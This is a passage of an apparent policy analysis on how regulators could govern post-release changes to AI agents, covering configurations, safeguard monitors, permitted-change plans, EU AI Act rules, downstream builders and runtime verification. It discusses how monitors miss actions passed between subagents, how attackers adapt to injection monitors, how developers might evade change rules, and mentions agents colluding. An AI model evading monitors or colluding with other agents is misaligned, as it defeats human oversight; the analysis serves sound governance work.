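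The developer could still try to get weaker configurations approved, such as one that only writes text, but it would have to prevent every user from using any others. A customer can connect a text-only model to tools with a short program, and someone who stole the weights could run any configuration.

The case for release therefore has to rest on safeguards. Help Net Security reports that during Astra's development OpenAI strengthened its isolated test environments, limits on network and tool access, encryption of the weights, and monitoring of the model's work as an agent. OpenAI paused work with Astra that did not meet the new requirements and planned to have government agencies and independent organisations test the model before release. Protecting the weights helps no matter which tools a customer uses. Monitoring depends more on the configuration, because a monitor that reads only the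 final answer will miss what an agent does before giving that answer.

This changes which configuration is the worst case. Suppose the model succeeds at 80% of dangerous tasks in a powerful configuration, and the monitor blocks 95% of those successes. An attacker then succeeds in 4% of attempts. In a weaker configuration, the model succeeds at only 60% of the tasks, but it passes work between subagents in a way the monitor tracks poorly, so the monitor blocks only 80% of the successes. The attacker now succeeds in 12% of attempts, three times as often, although the model is less capable.

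A test in the strongest configuration would have missed the more dangerous one. For a model above the threshold, the developer has to look for the configuration where safeguards are weakest, and a change that adds no capability can still need a new test. Repeated attempts also raise the risk. An attacker with a 4% chance of success per attempt has a 56% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts, unless the developer notices the earlier failures and closes the account.

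A single model may need both kinds of argument. OpenAI rates Astra Critical in cyber but only High in biology. The company can still use a worst-case capability test to argue that Astra is below Critical in biology, while its case in cyber depends on safeguards.

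## How could a permitted-change class cover the whole system?

An approval for later updates to a model like Astra would have to cap what the system can do in biology and keep its cyber safeguards working. A permitted-change class can do both only if it defines a change in a workable way. Regulators could define a change by the part of the system the developer alters, by its measured effect on capability, or by its effect on risk.

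### Three definitions of a change

The simplest definition lists the parts of the system, such as weights, tools and token limits, and requires a new assessment for any change beyond the listed limits. In the opening case, the developer adds a browser that wasn't among the tested tools, so it's clear before anyone runs a test that the change needs a new assessment, and an outsider can check this against a record of the configuration. The definition works badly when an edit looks minor but has a large effect. For example, the memory settings that added 36 points to GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 would probably have looked routine on a list of parts.

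A developer could instead measure capability and retest only if the score has risen by more than a set amount since the last full assessment. This works well for harmless retraining, such as a fine-tune for a politer tone, which the developer can release without a full retest if the model's hacking score stays the same. But the developer could also remove a safety filter without a retest, because the capability score would not change.

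A definition based on risk combines capability, access and safeguards. It measures risk by how much harm the people who can use the system could do with it, given the protections in place. Removing a filter or opening a restricted product to the public then counts as a change. The weakness is that a developer can offset a definite gain in capability with a safeguard that may fail. Suppose it adds the browser and, in the same update, a monitor for hidden instructions that, like Operator's, did well in testing. The assessed risk hasn't risen, but the monitor may catch far fewer attacks once attackers adapt to it, while the browser will keep working.

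A practical rule would use all three definitions. The list of parts settles easy cases with little work, and a measured score catches edits whose effect nobody foresaw. Each safeguard also needs its own minimum standard, so that a good result elsewhere can't make up for a weak one.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic's September 2026 release of one model as two products shows why the definition should include safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as "two configurations" of the same model. Fable 5.1 is for general use and has extra safeguards that block some tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 has more permissive safeguards in those areas, and only vetted people and organisations can access it directly. Anthropic judges that the underlying model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background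 make a known chemical or biological weapon.

Suppose Anthropic replaced the safeguards for every Fable customer with the Mythos safeguards, which lack the extra protection it added for the general release. The weights and tools would stay the same, and so would the score on any capability test run with the safeguards off. A rule based on weights or capability would allow the change, even though the public would lose that protection.

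A test with the safeguards on would detect a difference in performance, but not the difference in biological risk that matters here. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a blog post, reports that safeguards made Fable 5.1 score 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, the test of command-line work. A rule that limited changes in that score to 5 points would just catch the switch between the two, and a 6-point limit would miss it.

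The approval also has to record who may use each configuration, because Anthropic considers the Mythos safeguards acceptable for vetted organisations but not for everyone. It may have to name more than one model, too. In the previous pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a request about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity could trigger Fable's filters, and the less capable Opus 4.8 took over, according to iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use*. Anthropic expected this in fewer than 5% of sessions. Such a safeguard adds a second set of weights to the system, so replacing the fallback model would be a change of model even if the main one stayed fixed.

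Some changes to a safeguard don't make a system more dangerous. Anthropic adjusted Fable 5.1's filters to block fewer harmless requests than Fable 5's did at launch, and it now lets all users search source code for security flaws. If each adjustment required a full assessment, developers would have a reason to leave over-cautious filters alone. If adjusted filters instead had to meet a fixed standard, developers could make such improvements, and a filter that had become too weak would still fail.

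### The AI Act's rule for high-risk systems

The EU AI Act already has a change rule for whole systems. It covers AI systems the Act calls high-risk, such as those used in hiring and credit scoring. Before selling such a system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements for accuracy, record-keeping, human oversight and other matters. A "substantial modification" to the system requires a new assessment.

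Under Article 3(23), a change after release is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first conformity assessment and it affects compliance with the requirements. A change is also a substantial modification if it alters the purpose for which the system was assessed. *Update Opacity* (2026), a paper on the governance of AI updates, gives examples of a new purpose, such as a different group of patients or a switch from supporting decisions to making them automatically.

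Article 43(4) adds a rule for systems that continue to learn after release. Changes to such a system are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. This rule resembles the change plans for medical devices. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) traces the idea to other EU product law. Under the Machinery Regulation, for example, a substantial modification is one that the manufacturer did not plan and that creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk.

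For example, a provider might offer an agent that ranks job applicants for a recruiter. If the provider's first assessment covers adding a second applicant database and raising the token limit, the provider can make both changes later without a new assessment. It needs a new one if the agent starts rejecting applicants with no recruiter involved, because the agent's purpose has changed.

For a fixed model, Article 3(23) is more useful than Article 43(4), which applies to systems that continue to learn, because adding a tool doesn't make a system one of these. Stored memory is harder to classify. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) counts accumulating memory as a form of adaptiveness after deployment, so a provider might be able to use Article 43(4) for a memory feature with limits set in advance. The paper also concludes that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts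 in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements.

The rule doesn't directly bind general-purpose models, because conformity assessments belong to the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. The chapter on general-purpose models requires no such assessment, so a model provider has no initial assessment in which to list planned changes. Nannini and colleagues explain that when a company builds an agent on another firm's model, it creates a second regulated object, the system, and the two providers can have different duties.

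Many agents fall outside the rule as well. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that most of the Act's duties for AI systems apply only to high-risk ones. In their survey of agent types, Nannini and colleagues class recruitment agents as high-risk, but not ordinary coding agents, which are more likely to be good at hacking. The rule also tests whether the high-risk requirements are met, not how far a system is from a dangerous-capability threshold. Regulators could borrow the rule's structure for general-purpose systems, but they would need different tests.

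### Published proposals

The closest published proposal for AI agents comes from banking. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft circulated for comment, suggest that a bank keep a "profile" of every agent it deploys. The profile identifies the model version, the harness, the tools, the credentials (which determine what the agent can access), the operating environment and the person accountable for it. For a deployment D, they write the scope of the approval as

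S(D) = (T, O, A⁺, A⁻, C).

T is how much the agent does without a person, on a five-step scale. O is the setting where it works, such as fraud checks for retail customers. A⁺ and A⁻ are the actions it may and may not take, and C is the set of controls around the agent. The bank's claim that the agent is reliable covers only this scope, so the claim lapses if any element no longer holds.

Each profile has an expiry date and a list of changes that would void it or require some retesting. A new setting, a more consequential kind of action, the loss of a critical control, or a change of model or harness "that can alter tested behavior" would ordinarily void it. The last category is broad, since even a small prompt edit can alter tested behavior. Hsu and colleagues want the system to distinguish between changes that void a profile, changes that require a partial retest and changes that have no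 effect. They also set pass-or-fail floors for safety, so that high average performance can't hide a critical failure.

An agent can leave its approved scope without anyone editing it. Suppose a bank approves an agent on the condition that staff check each important action. If the logs show that staff accept every proposal within a second, Hsu and colleagues would classify the agent as more autonomous than its settings suggest. To check for this, the bank could occasionally insert harmless but wrong proposals and count how many the staff catch.

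Akhtyamov (2026), in *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface*, proposes that a lender keep an agent's weights fixed and let software revise only the harness. The software may choose from a fixed set of edits, and each edit must reduce the targeted kind of error by a statistically significant amount and turn no more than 0.5% of previously correct answers wrong. The system logs every decision before it deploys anything. Akhtyamov argues that a provider could describe the set of edits and both checks in its technical documentation, which would make the edits predetermined changes under Article 43(4).

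In a simulation of screening customers for financial crime, the checks admitted 144 of 7,449 proposed edits, and none of these edits led to more errors on separate cases. When Akhtyamov replaced the checks with a simpler test that admitted any edit that reduced the visible errors, the software admitted 309 harmful edits. In one group of runs, false alarms fell to the ideal level, but the system missed 79.7% of the cases it should have flagged because it had largely stopped raising alarms. Any definition based on a single measured effect could fail in the same way. However, the simulation contained no language model, and the separate cases closely resembled the ones used for the checks, so the lack of harmful edits under the original checks is weak evidence about real agents.

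Other proposals cover parts of the problem. *Recursive Governance* (2026) recommends a registry of system prompts. For each approved prompt, the registry stores a hash, a short code computed from the text, which changes if anyone edits the prompt. If the hash of the running prompt doesn't match, the agent stops until someone reviews the change. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) calls for written procedures for managing configurations. It also calls for reassessment at regular intervals, after major changes, and when unexpected risks are discovered.

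*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) offers a template for safety cases that developers update while a system is in use and still changing, including through scaffold updates and new tools. The template's main claim is that the system "remains acceptably safe after update U". A developer supports this claim with a formal change procedure, a comparison with the previous version or another system, and safety indicators that stay within limits set in advance.

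Comparing each version only with the previous one can miss a gradual decline, and a test with few tasks will rarely find a statistically significant difference. Lee and colleagues illustrate their approach with a system that evaluates government tenders, but that example uses a different template, so the template for updates still has no worked example.

In an older precedent from aviation, *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) shows how to link a safety case to measurements from operation, using the example of an aircraft that taxis by itself. When the measurements differ from what the safety case assumed, the operator revises the estimate of risk. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) argues that safety arguments for AI agents should likewise track both changed assumptions and events that invalidate the argument.

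None of these proposals sets advance limits on dangerous capabilities, such as hacking or help with weapons, for a general-purpose agent. Hsu and colleagues cover reliability in a bank, and Akhtyamov covers errors in financial screening. No regulator appears to have approved a plan of this kind for a general-purpose agent. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) treats how to assess changes to agents after release as unresolved, and *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) lists how to control prompt and scaffold updates among the field's open questions. Hsu and colleagues and Akhtyamov both report that the model-risk guidance US banking regulators revised in April 2026 excludes generative and agentic AI.

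### A plan for one agent

The following plan, with invented numbers, illustrates the approach for an agent that maintains software for business customers and runs on the developer's own servers. In the last full assessment, the agent solved 40% of a private set of hacking tasks in the strongest configuration the plan allows, with safeguards off. The threshold is 55% and the developer keeps a 10-point margin, so the approval holds for scores up to 45%. In biology, the model is already past a threshold, and the approval depends on a filter.

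| Part of the system | What the approval covers |
|---|---|
| Weights | One model file, identified by its hash |
| Tools and permissions | Reading and editing files in the customer's project; running code on an isolated machine without internet access |
| Computing | At most 500,000 tokens per attempt, 8 parallel attempts, and 2.5 million tokens per task in total |
| Document stores | The customer's project and a named collection of public programming manuals |
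| Instructions and scaffold | Any revision that keeps the hacking score at or below 45% |
| Safeguards | A biology filter that catches at least 95% of a fixed set of dangerous requests; hacking monitors on every account |
| Access | Businesses whose identity the developer has checked |

A proposed change has one of three outcomes.

- Proceed: the change stays within limits that the full assessment already covered. The developer records it and releases it.
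- Notify: the plan permits this kind of change, but its effect has to be measured. The developer runs a short test, confirms that the result is within the limits, and sends it to the approving body before release.
- Retest: the change is not on the list, or it exceeds a limit. The developer needs a new full assessment before release.

Suppose the agent now makes four attempts of up to 250,000 tokens each, or up to 1 million in total. The developer proposes these changes in order.

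| Change | Result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Raise the limit per attempt to 400,000 tokens | 4 × 400,000 = 1.6 million tokens per task | Proceed |
| 2. Raise the number of parallel attempts to eight | 8 × 400,000 = 3.2 million tokens per task | Retest |
| 3. Give the model fuller error messages | Hacking score rises from 40% to 43% | Notify |
| 4. Connect a private database of unfixed software flaws | Store not on the list | Retest |
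| 5. Relax the biology filter to reduce false alarms | Filter catches 92% of dangerous requests instead of 97% | Retest |

Either of the first two changes would be acceptable alone. Eight attempts at the original 250,000 tokens each would use 2 million, which is under the limit. The two changes together exceed the limit, so the plan needs to cap total tokens as well as each setting. The developer can avoid the retest by making six attempts instead of eight, which uses 2.4 million tokens and leaves 100,000 for choosing the best answer.

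Scaffold revisions need a measurement because nobody can tell from the code whether an edit like the one to the error messages adds half a point or ten. The developer runs the short test at the plan's full token budget and compares later scores with the same 45% limit. A second revision worth 3 points would therefore raise the score from 43% to 46% and require a full assessment.

The database leaves the weights, the tools and the token limit unchanged, but it could bring a large asset gain in hacking. The fifth change adds no capability, so a rule that considered only the hacking score would have approved it. But it raises the share of dangerous biology requests that get through from 3% to 8%. The developer can keep the old filter running until the new one reaches 95%.

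### Cost, delay, gaming and false precision

Plans like this cost money even when they avoid the need for full assessments. If the short hacking test takes 1,600 runs, it would cost up to about $16,000 at AISI's average price. A developer that tested a new scaffold every week would then spend up to about $830,000 a year. Combining the revisions into monthly releases would reduce that to about $190,000, but customers would wait longer for improvements.

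Goemans and colleagues consider a broader version of the cost objection, that regulating systems as well as models would spread resources too thin and create a patchwork of rules. They reply that governments that wait until model-level rules have clearly failed will have no replacement ready. They also doubt that requiring advanced safety work from most companies that build on leading models would be feasible or useful. Limiting such plans to agents near or above a threshold would therefore remove much of the cost.

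Shared platforms can further reduce the work of assessment. The bank BNY reports that 20,000 of its employees are building agents, which is too many agents to assess one by one. Under Hsu and colleagues' proposal, the bank would assess the common platform once, and each agent would inherit its limits. But a breach of those limits would void the profile of every agent that relies on the platform.

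Delay is a stronger objection when attackers have already found a way around a safeguard, because a fix can't wait for a full assessment. The plan should let the developer immediately release any change that only restricts the agent, then test it afterwards. The test still matters because a stricter filter might send more requests to a weaker fallback model. The developer should also keep the last approved version ready to undo a change that goes wrong.

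Advance approval can speed up other repairs. In Akhtyamov's simulation, the automatic system with its two checks made fewer errors while adapting to a new rule than a system that waited for an engineer's repair, which arrived 2,000 cases later. In the medium-difficulty runs, the automatic system made 82 to 236 more errors than an ideal system, and the one that waited made 293 to 455 more than the ideal. This result depends on the 2,000-case delay, which Akhtyamov assumed. In the hardest runs, the engineer's repair did better.

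Companies may also try to get around any fixed limit. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) describes how a company could steer a high-risk system with prompts instead of fine-tuning it, then argue that it hadn't made a substantial modification, even if the effect was the same. The illustrative plan removes most of that advantage, because a new prompt has to meet the same hacking limit. A developer could still get around the token limit by splitting one long job into several "tasks", so the limit should also apply to each account over a period such as a day.

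Auditors would need reliable records to detect this. Ansari examined 20 ways to monitor, verify or enforce rules when a model runs, and found that companies already use the technology behind 15 of them. But these methods are ready only if the company cooperates and users have limited skills. None of the 20 was adequate against a state determined to evade the rules on its own servers. This kind of plan therefore suits a company that accepts audits, but offers little protection against one that falsifies its logs.

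The exact numbers in a plan can also look more certain than they are. With 1,600 runs, a score of 43% has a standard error of up to 1.2 points, so the true score could easily be 41% or 45%. The 10-point margin is meant to absorb errors of this size, but neither the margin nor more runs of the same tasks can correct for tasks that poorly represent real attacks. So the approval should expire after a fixed period even if the developer has changed nothing. Hsu and colleagues suggest a stricter option, in which a profile lapses after a set number of days unless the owner renews it with fresh information.

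A precise limit can also block a good change. In the hardest group of Akhtyamov's runs, the 0.5% tolerance rejected the exactly correct repair 24 times because random errors looked like damage from the edit. The system recovered in only five of those ten runs. With a 1% tolerance, it recovered in all ten and admitted no harmful edits. Akhtyamov plans to scale the tolerance to the expected amount of random error. The body that approves changes to an agent could do the same by measuring how much the score varies between identical runs before it sets a limit.

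## Who answers for changes made by outside builders?

Limits on every part of a system are easiest to enforce when one company owns the model, the scaffold and the servers, but ownership is often split among several companies. A firm that knows little about the model may add a tool, and the developer that tested the model may never find out.

### One chain of companies

Suppose a developer trains a model and a cloud company hosts it. A small firm buys access from the cloud company and builds an agent that looks for security flaws in industrial networks. A power company buys the agent and gives it access to the company's network diagrams and past security reports. All four can change the system's capabilities.

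| Change | Who knows about it | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer releases a retrained version | The developer; the others know what it publishes | The developer; the cloud company, by not offering the version |
| The cloud company raises the token limit | The cloud company and its customers | The cloud company; the developer, if their contract allows it |
| The agent firm builds a better scaffold | The agent firm; the cloud company sees the requests but not the software behind them | The agent firm; the cloud company, by closing the account |
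| The power company connects its documents | The power company; the agent firm, if it runs the connection | Either of them; the cloud company, by blocking requests |

The scaffold and the private documents could increase hacking ability the most, and the developer may see neither. The documents pass through the cloud company's servers whenever the agent sends them to the model, but the company may have promised not to read them.

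*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes the same division of knowledge. Users understand best what they will do with a system but may not know about weaknesses that arose earlier in the chain, and no single company controls all of it. According to *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), Cobbe and colleagues call the limit of how far a company can see along the chain its "accountability horizon". This limit usually lies just past the company's contract partners. The developer in the example deals with the cloud company and may not know that the power company exists.

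### Contracts and liability

Contracts tend to shift responsibility from providers to users. *Where Accountability Lives* (2026) reports Treude's analysis of 14 policy documents covering nine coding assistants and similar tools. The providers gave users the rights to the output and made them responsible for its correctness, legality and consequences. That is reasonable for a programmer who reads every suggestion, but less so when an agent plans and makes large changes itself. *Regulating AI Agents* warns that such shifts weaken risk management when the people responsible lack practical control.

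The economics of accident law offers a better principle, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies to AI. Liability should fall on whoever can reduce the expected harm at the lowest cost. If several parties can reduce it, each should bear some liability, or it will spend too little on prevention. In the example, the agent firm can test its scaffold most cheaply, and the power company can best judge which documents the agent needs. The paper argues that present rules often don't follow this principle. An employee who approves an agent's last step can be liable while the designer of the retrieval system that caused the error is not.

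Some rules are moving closer to the principle. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that the EU's revised Product Liability Directive extends strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, to makers of defective components and software. The paper also proposes a register of who holds each layer of an AI system. Under this proposal, a company would not be responsible for layers it can't control merely because it owns the finished product. In Singapore, organisations remain legally accountable for their agents whether or not they follow the country's voluntary framework of January 2026, according to *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026).

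Liability gives companies a reason to be careful, but it doesn't settle who must retest a system after a change. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) treats this as an open research problem, including who may suspend an approval when someone connects an agent to new tools.

### Duties on the builder

One option is to make the company that built the system responsible. Goemans and colleagues would limit this duty to products that are significantly more capable than their base model, such as some coding assistants and general-purpose agents. Their makers could run safety tests and add safeguards much as model developers do. The model's developer could help by publishing detailed documentation and explaining what its tests did and didn't cover.

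Goemans and colleagues concede that it is hard to find the relevant providers among so many. The duty is also circular, because the agent firm in the example can't know that its scaffold adds a significant gain until it has run the kind of test the duty would require. A regulator could start with a short, standard test for agents in risky fields such as hacking, and require more only for those that show a large gain.

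*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) defines a downstream developer as anyone who modifies another company's model, whether by fine-tuning it or by adding a scaffold. The paper reports that the model-sharing site Hugging Face hosted over 900,000 models, many of them apparently modified versions of others. It also reports that Microsoft's service for building on OpenAI's models grew from over 1,000 organisations in early 2023 to over 18,000 by the end of that year. Neither figure is a count of builders of powerful agents, who are probably a small minority. Williams and colleagues found few verified cases of harm caused by a modification, perhaps because the causal link is hard to prove.

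They compare three policies:

- Governments could regulate builders directly, for example by requiring them to test modified models for new dangerous capabilities and report incidents.
- Governments could make the original developers reduce the risk, through safeguards or limits on what builders may modify.
- Governments could pass no new rules, and instead issue voluntary guidance and clarify how existing liability law applies.

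Williams and colleagues recommend voluntary guidance and, where governments regulate the original developers, duties on those developers. They would add targeted duties for builders who could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. The original developers can't foresee every modification, and might ban harmless ones to protect themselves. But builders who use a model only through a paid interface may lack the access they need to find or fix a problem.

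Developers have even less control over upgrades that leave the weights unchanged. A developer can refuse to offer fine-tuning, but a scaffold is the builder's own software, so the developer can only limit how it uses the model, by capping tokens, monitoring use or closing accounts. The EU's rule for companies that modify another firm's model doesn't cover these upgrades, because it measures modifications by training compute.

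### Duties on large companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that the law should cover companies instead of particular models or uses. Their sample wording covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on research and development of advanced AI models in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They compare AI developers to banks, where a failure in internal processes can make a safe product dangerous overnight, whereas a drug rarely becomes riskier after it leaves the factory.

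Their proposal avoids having to define a new model. A strict definition would require a disclosure after every small edit to a scaffold, while a loose one could miss an important upgrade. Companies would instead report at regular intervals on major new capabilities in any of their models or systems. Between reports, they would disclose any major decision likely to bring a substantial gain, whether it involved new weights or a new system around old ones. A decision to switch on the memory settings that raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 could therefore require disclosure.

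This would end arguments over whether a model with a browser is a new model, but not over whether the browser's effect is "substantial". Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that detecting and measuring new capabilities would remain difficult. They worry less that companies would split spending among subsidiaries, because courts and regulators already have ways to treat related firms as one.

Goemans and colleagues support placing duties on organisations as a foundation for other rules. A company could, for instance, require an extra internal review before releasing a longer reasoning setting or a new scaffold. They worry that staff might treat such reviews as paperwork, and that licensing could protect established companies from competitors. They also think the approach works poorly for open-weight models and projects that have no single organisation in charge.

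Ball and Ramakrishnan disagree with Williams and colleagues mainly about small builders with powerful products. Both would start with the large developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan set the spending threshold high to spare start-ups the burden and let regulators concentrate on the five to ten American firms at the frontier. The agent firm in the example would have no duties under their rule, however good its product was at hacking, whereas Williams and colleagues would keep the option of regulating it.

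The evidence on scaffolds favours Williams and colleagues on this point. Poetiq's large gain on abstract puzzles came from a team of six, so spending is a poor guide to who can upgrade a model. Even a rich builder might escape the $1 billion test, because the sample wording covers developing or training models and doesn't mention scaffolds. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that their approach may cover too little if dangerous capabilities spread to models well behind the frontier, and that they don't have a very good answer for those models.

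### Rules for agents and monitoring in the cloud

Rules for agents would limit what an agent may do on its own, whoever built it. Goemans and colleagues suggest limits on access, a unique identifier for each agent, and common protocols for agents to communicate with each other. If the agent in the example attacked another company's network, an identifier could help the victim trace it to the firm responsible. Goemans and colleagues also want tests of several agents together, since agents can collude or work against each other in ways that a test of one model won't reveal. Identifiers and access limits don't measure capability, so they can't replace a test of the scaffold.

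How much a cloud company could monitor depends on what the customer buys. If the company hosts the model, it could use software that keeps records only when a precise filter detects a particular misuse, such as work on a pathogen. A customer that rents chips and runs its own model is harder to monitor without reading confidential data. Goemans and colleagues think identity checks, content scans and monitoring of computing patterns work best together. An alert from a content scan and a surge in computing might together justify checking selected records, unless a verified customer had a legitimate reason for both.

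The security agent in the example would set off both signals every day in its normal work. The cloud company would have to rely on what it knew about the firm, but attackers can pose as security testers, as GTG-1002 did. Privacy is an even larger obstacle, and Goemans and colleagues acknowledge it as a problem. Ansari notes that inspecting individual requests is legally closer to the surveillance of communications than to financial reporting.

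Some hosts already add their own controls. Google's cloud service keeps prompts and answers for 60 days for certain models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos, regardless of the developer's retention rules. A builder on Google's cloud that reads only Anthropic's terms will therefore miss some of the rules that apply to its product.

### Can anyone verify a change at run time?

All these duties require evidence of what a system is doing. Ansari's survey covers 20 mechanisms that could supply or act on this evidence: six for monitoring, seven for verifying that the monitoring is truthful, and seven for enforcing limits. Ansari rated each on a four-point scale, using research papers and product documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon, and chose the more cautious rating when sources disagreed.

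| Rating | Meaning | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | A major provider already uses the underlying technology | 15 | Counting the tokens in each request |
| Near-term | The technology exists but needs two to three years of integration | 2 | Hardware that certifies how an answer was computed |
| Requires research | Important parts are missing, for perhaps five to ten years | 2 | A mathematical proof that a stated model produced an answer |
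| Speculative | Only an academic idea | 1 | Measuring the energy used for each answer as a regulatory signal |

A mechanism labeled "currently deployable" may still be hard for outsiders to verify or vary between providers. Reporting capability test results gets the label because companies already publish them, but nobody outside can confirm from the report that the company ran the test as described. For output filtering, Amazon sells a configurable filter, while OpenAI offers a free checking service that the builder has to call separately, so a rule that merely required "output filtering" would mean something different on each platform.

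Ansari then rated every mechanism against four kinds of adversary (developers, deployers, users and people who modify a model), each with low, medium or high resources. Thirteen of the 20 mechanisms are adequate against a user with few resources, but only three are adequate against a user with the resources of a state. None is adequate against a state that runs the model on its own servers, although certified hardware, signed records of tool calls, and rate limits give partial protection.

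A second person independently rated seven of the mechanisms, chosen at random. The raters agreed on five, and the second rater was one step more cautious on the other two. The agreement score was 0.74, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, but it falls to 0.53 if small disagreements count as much as large ones. Both disputed mechanisms are among the 15, so using the second rater's ratings would reduce that number to 13. The second rater checked the readiness ratings but not the ratings against adversaries, which rest on one author's judgement in a preprint. Product documentation also describes what a company offers, not how well it works under attack.

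Ansari considers verification the best defence against secret fine-tuning, because it can reveal that a different model is running. It would not detect a new scaffold, which leaves the weights unchanged. Signed records of tool calls could reveal a new tool, but only if the calls go through the provider that signs them. A regulator would still need the builder's own records to know that the scaffold had changed.

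### Limits and preparation

These controls cannot stop every misuse, especially on a user's own computer, so Goemans and colleagues want societies to prepare for harm as well as try to prevent it. Power companies and hospitals can strengthen their networks against attacks, whichever model the attacker uses. An AISI programme looks for such weaknesses by studying how people use AI in practice, including how autonomous agents affect financial markets.

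| Option | Privacy | Number of builders | Locally run open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties on builders | Incident reports may contain customer data | The main obstacle | Work for known companies, not anonymous users |
| Duties on large companies | Little effect on customers | Few companies to supervise, but small builders escape | Cover the developer before release, not users afterwards |
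| Rules for agents | Identifiers can reveal who does what | Shared platforms could apply them to many builders | Users can remove identifiers and limits |
| Cloud monitoring | The main obstacle | A few cloud companies serve many builders | No effect |
| Preparation for harm | Little effect in most cases | Doesn't depend on who the builders are | Still works |

Goemans and colleagues want work on these options to begin before model-level rules fail, because the options take time to mature. They don't claim that all of them are ready, and critics could reply that it is too early to build rules on options with so many gaps. Most of these authors work for Google DeepMind, whose parent company also sells cloud computing, so their employer has a stake in who carries the duties.

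Their answer is a good reason to start research and small trials now, but not to put every duty into law at once. A modest first step would be to require builders of hacking agents to keep a dated record of their scaffold, tools and token limits. This wouldn't require anyone to read customers' requests, and it would give investigators somewhere to start after an incident.
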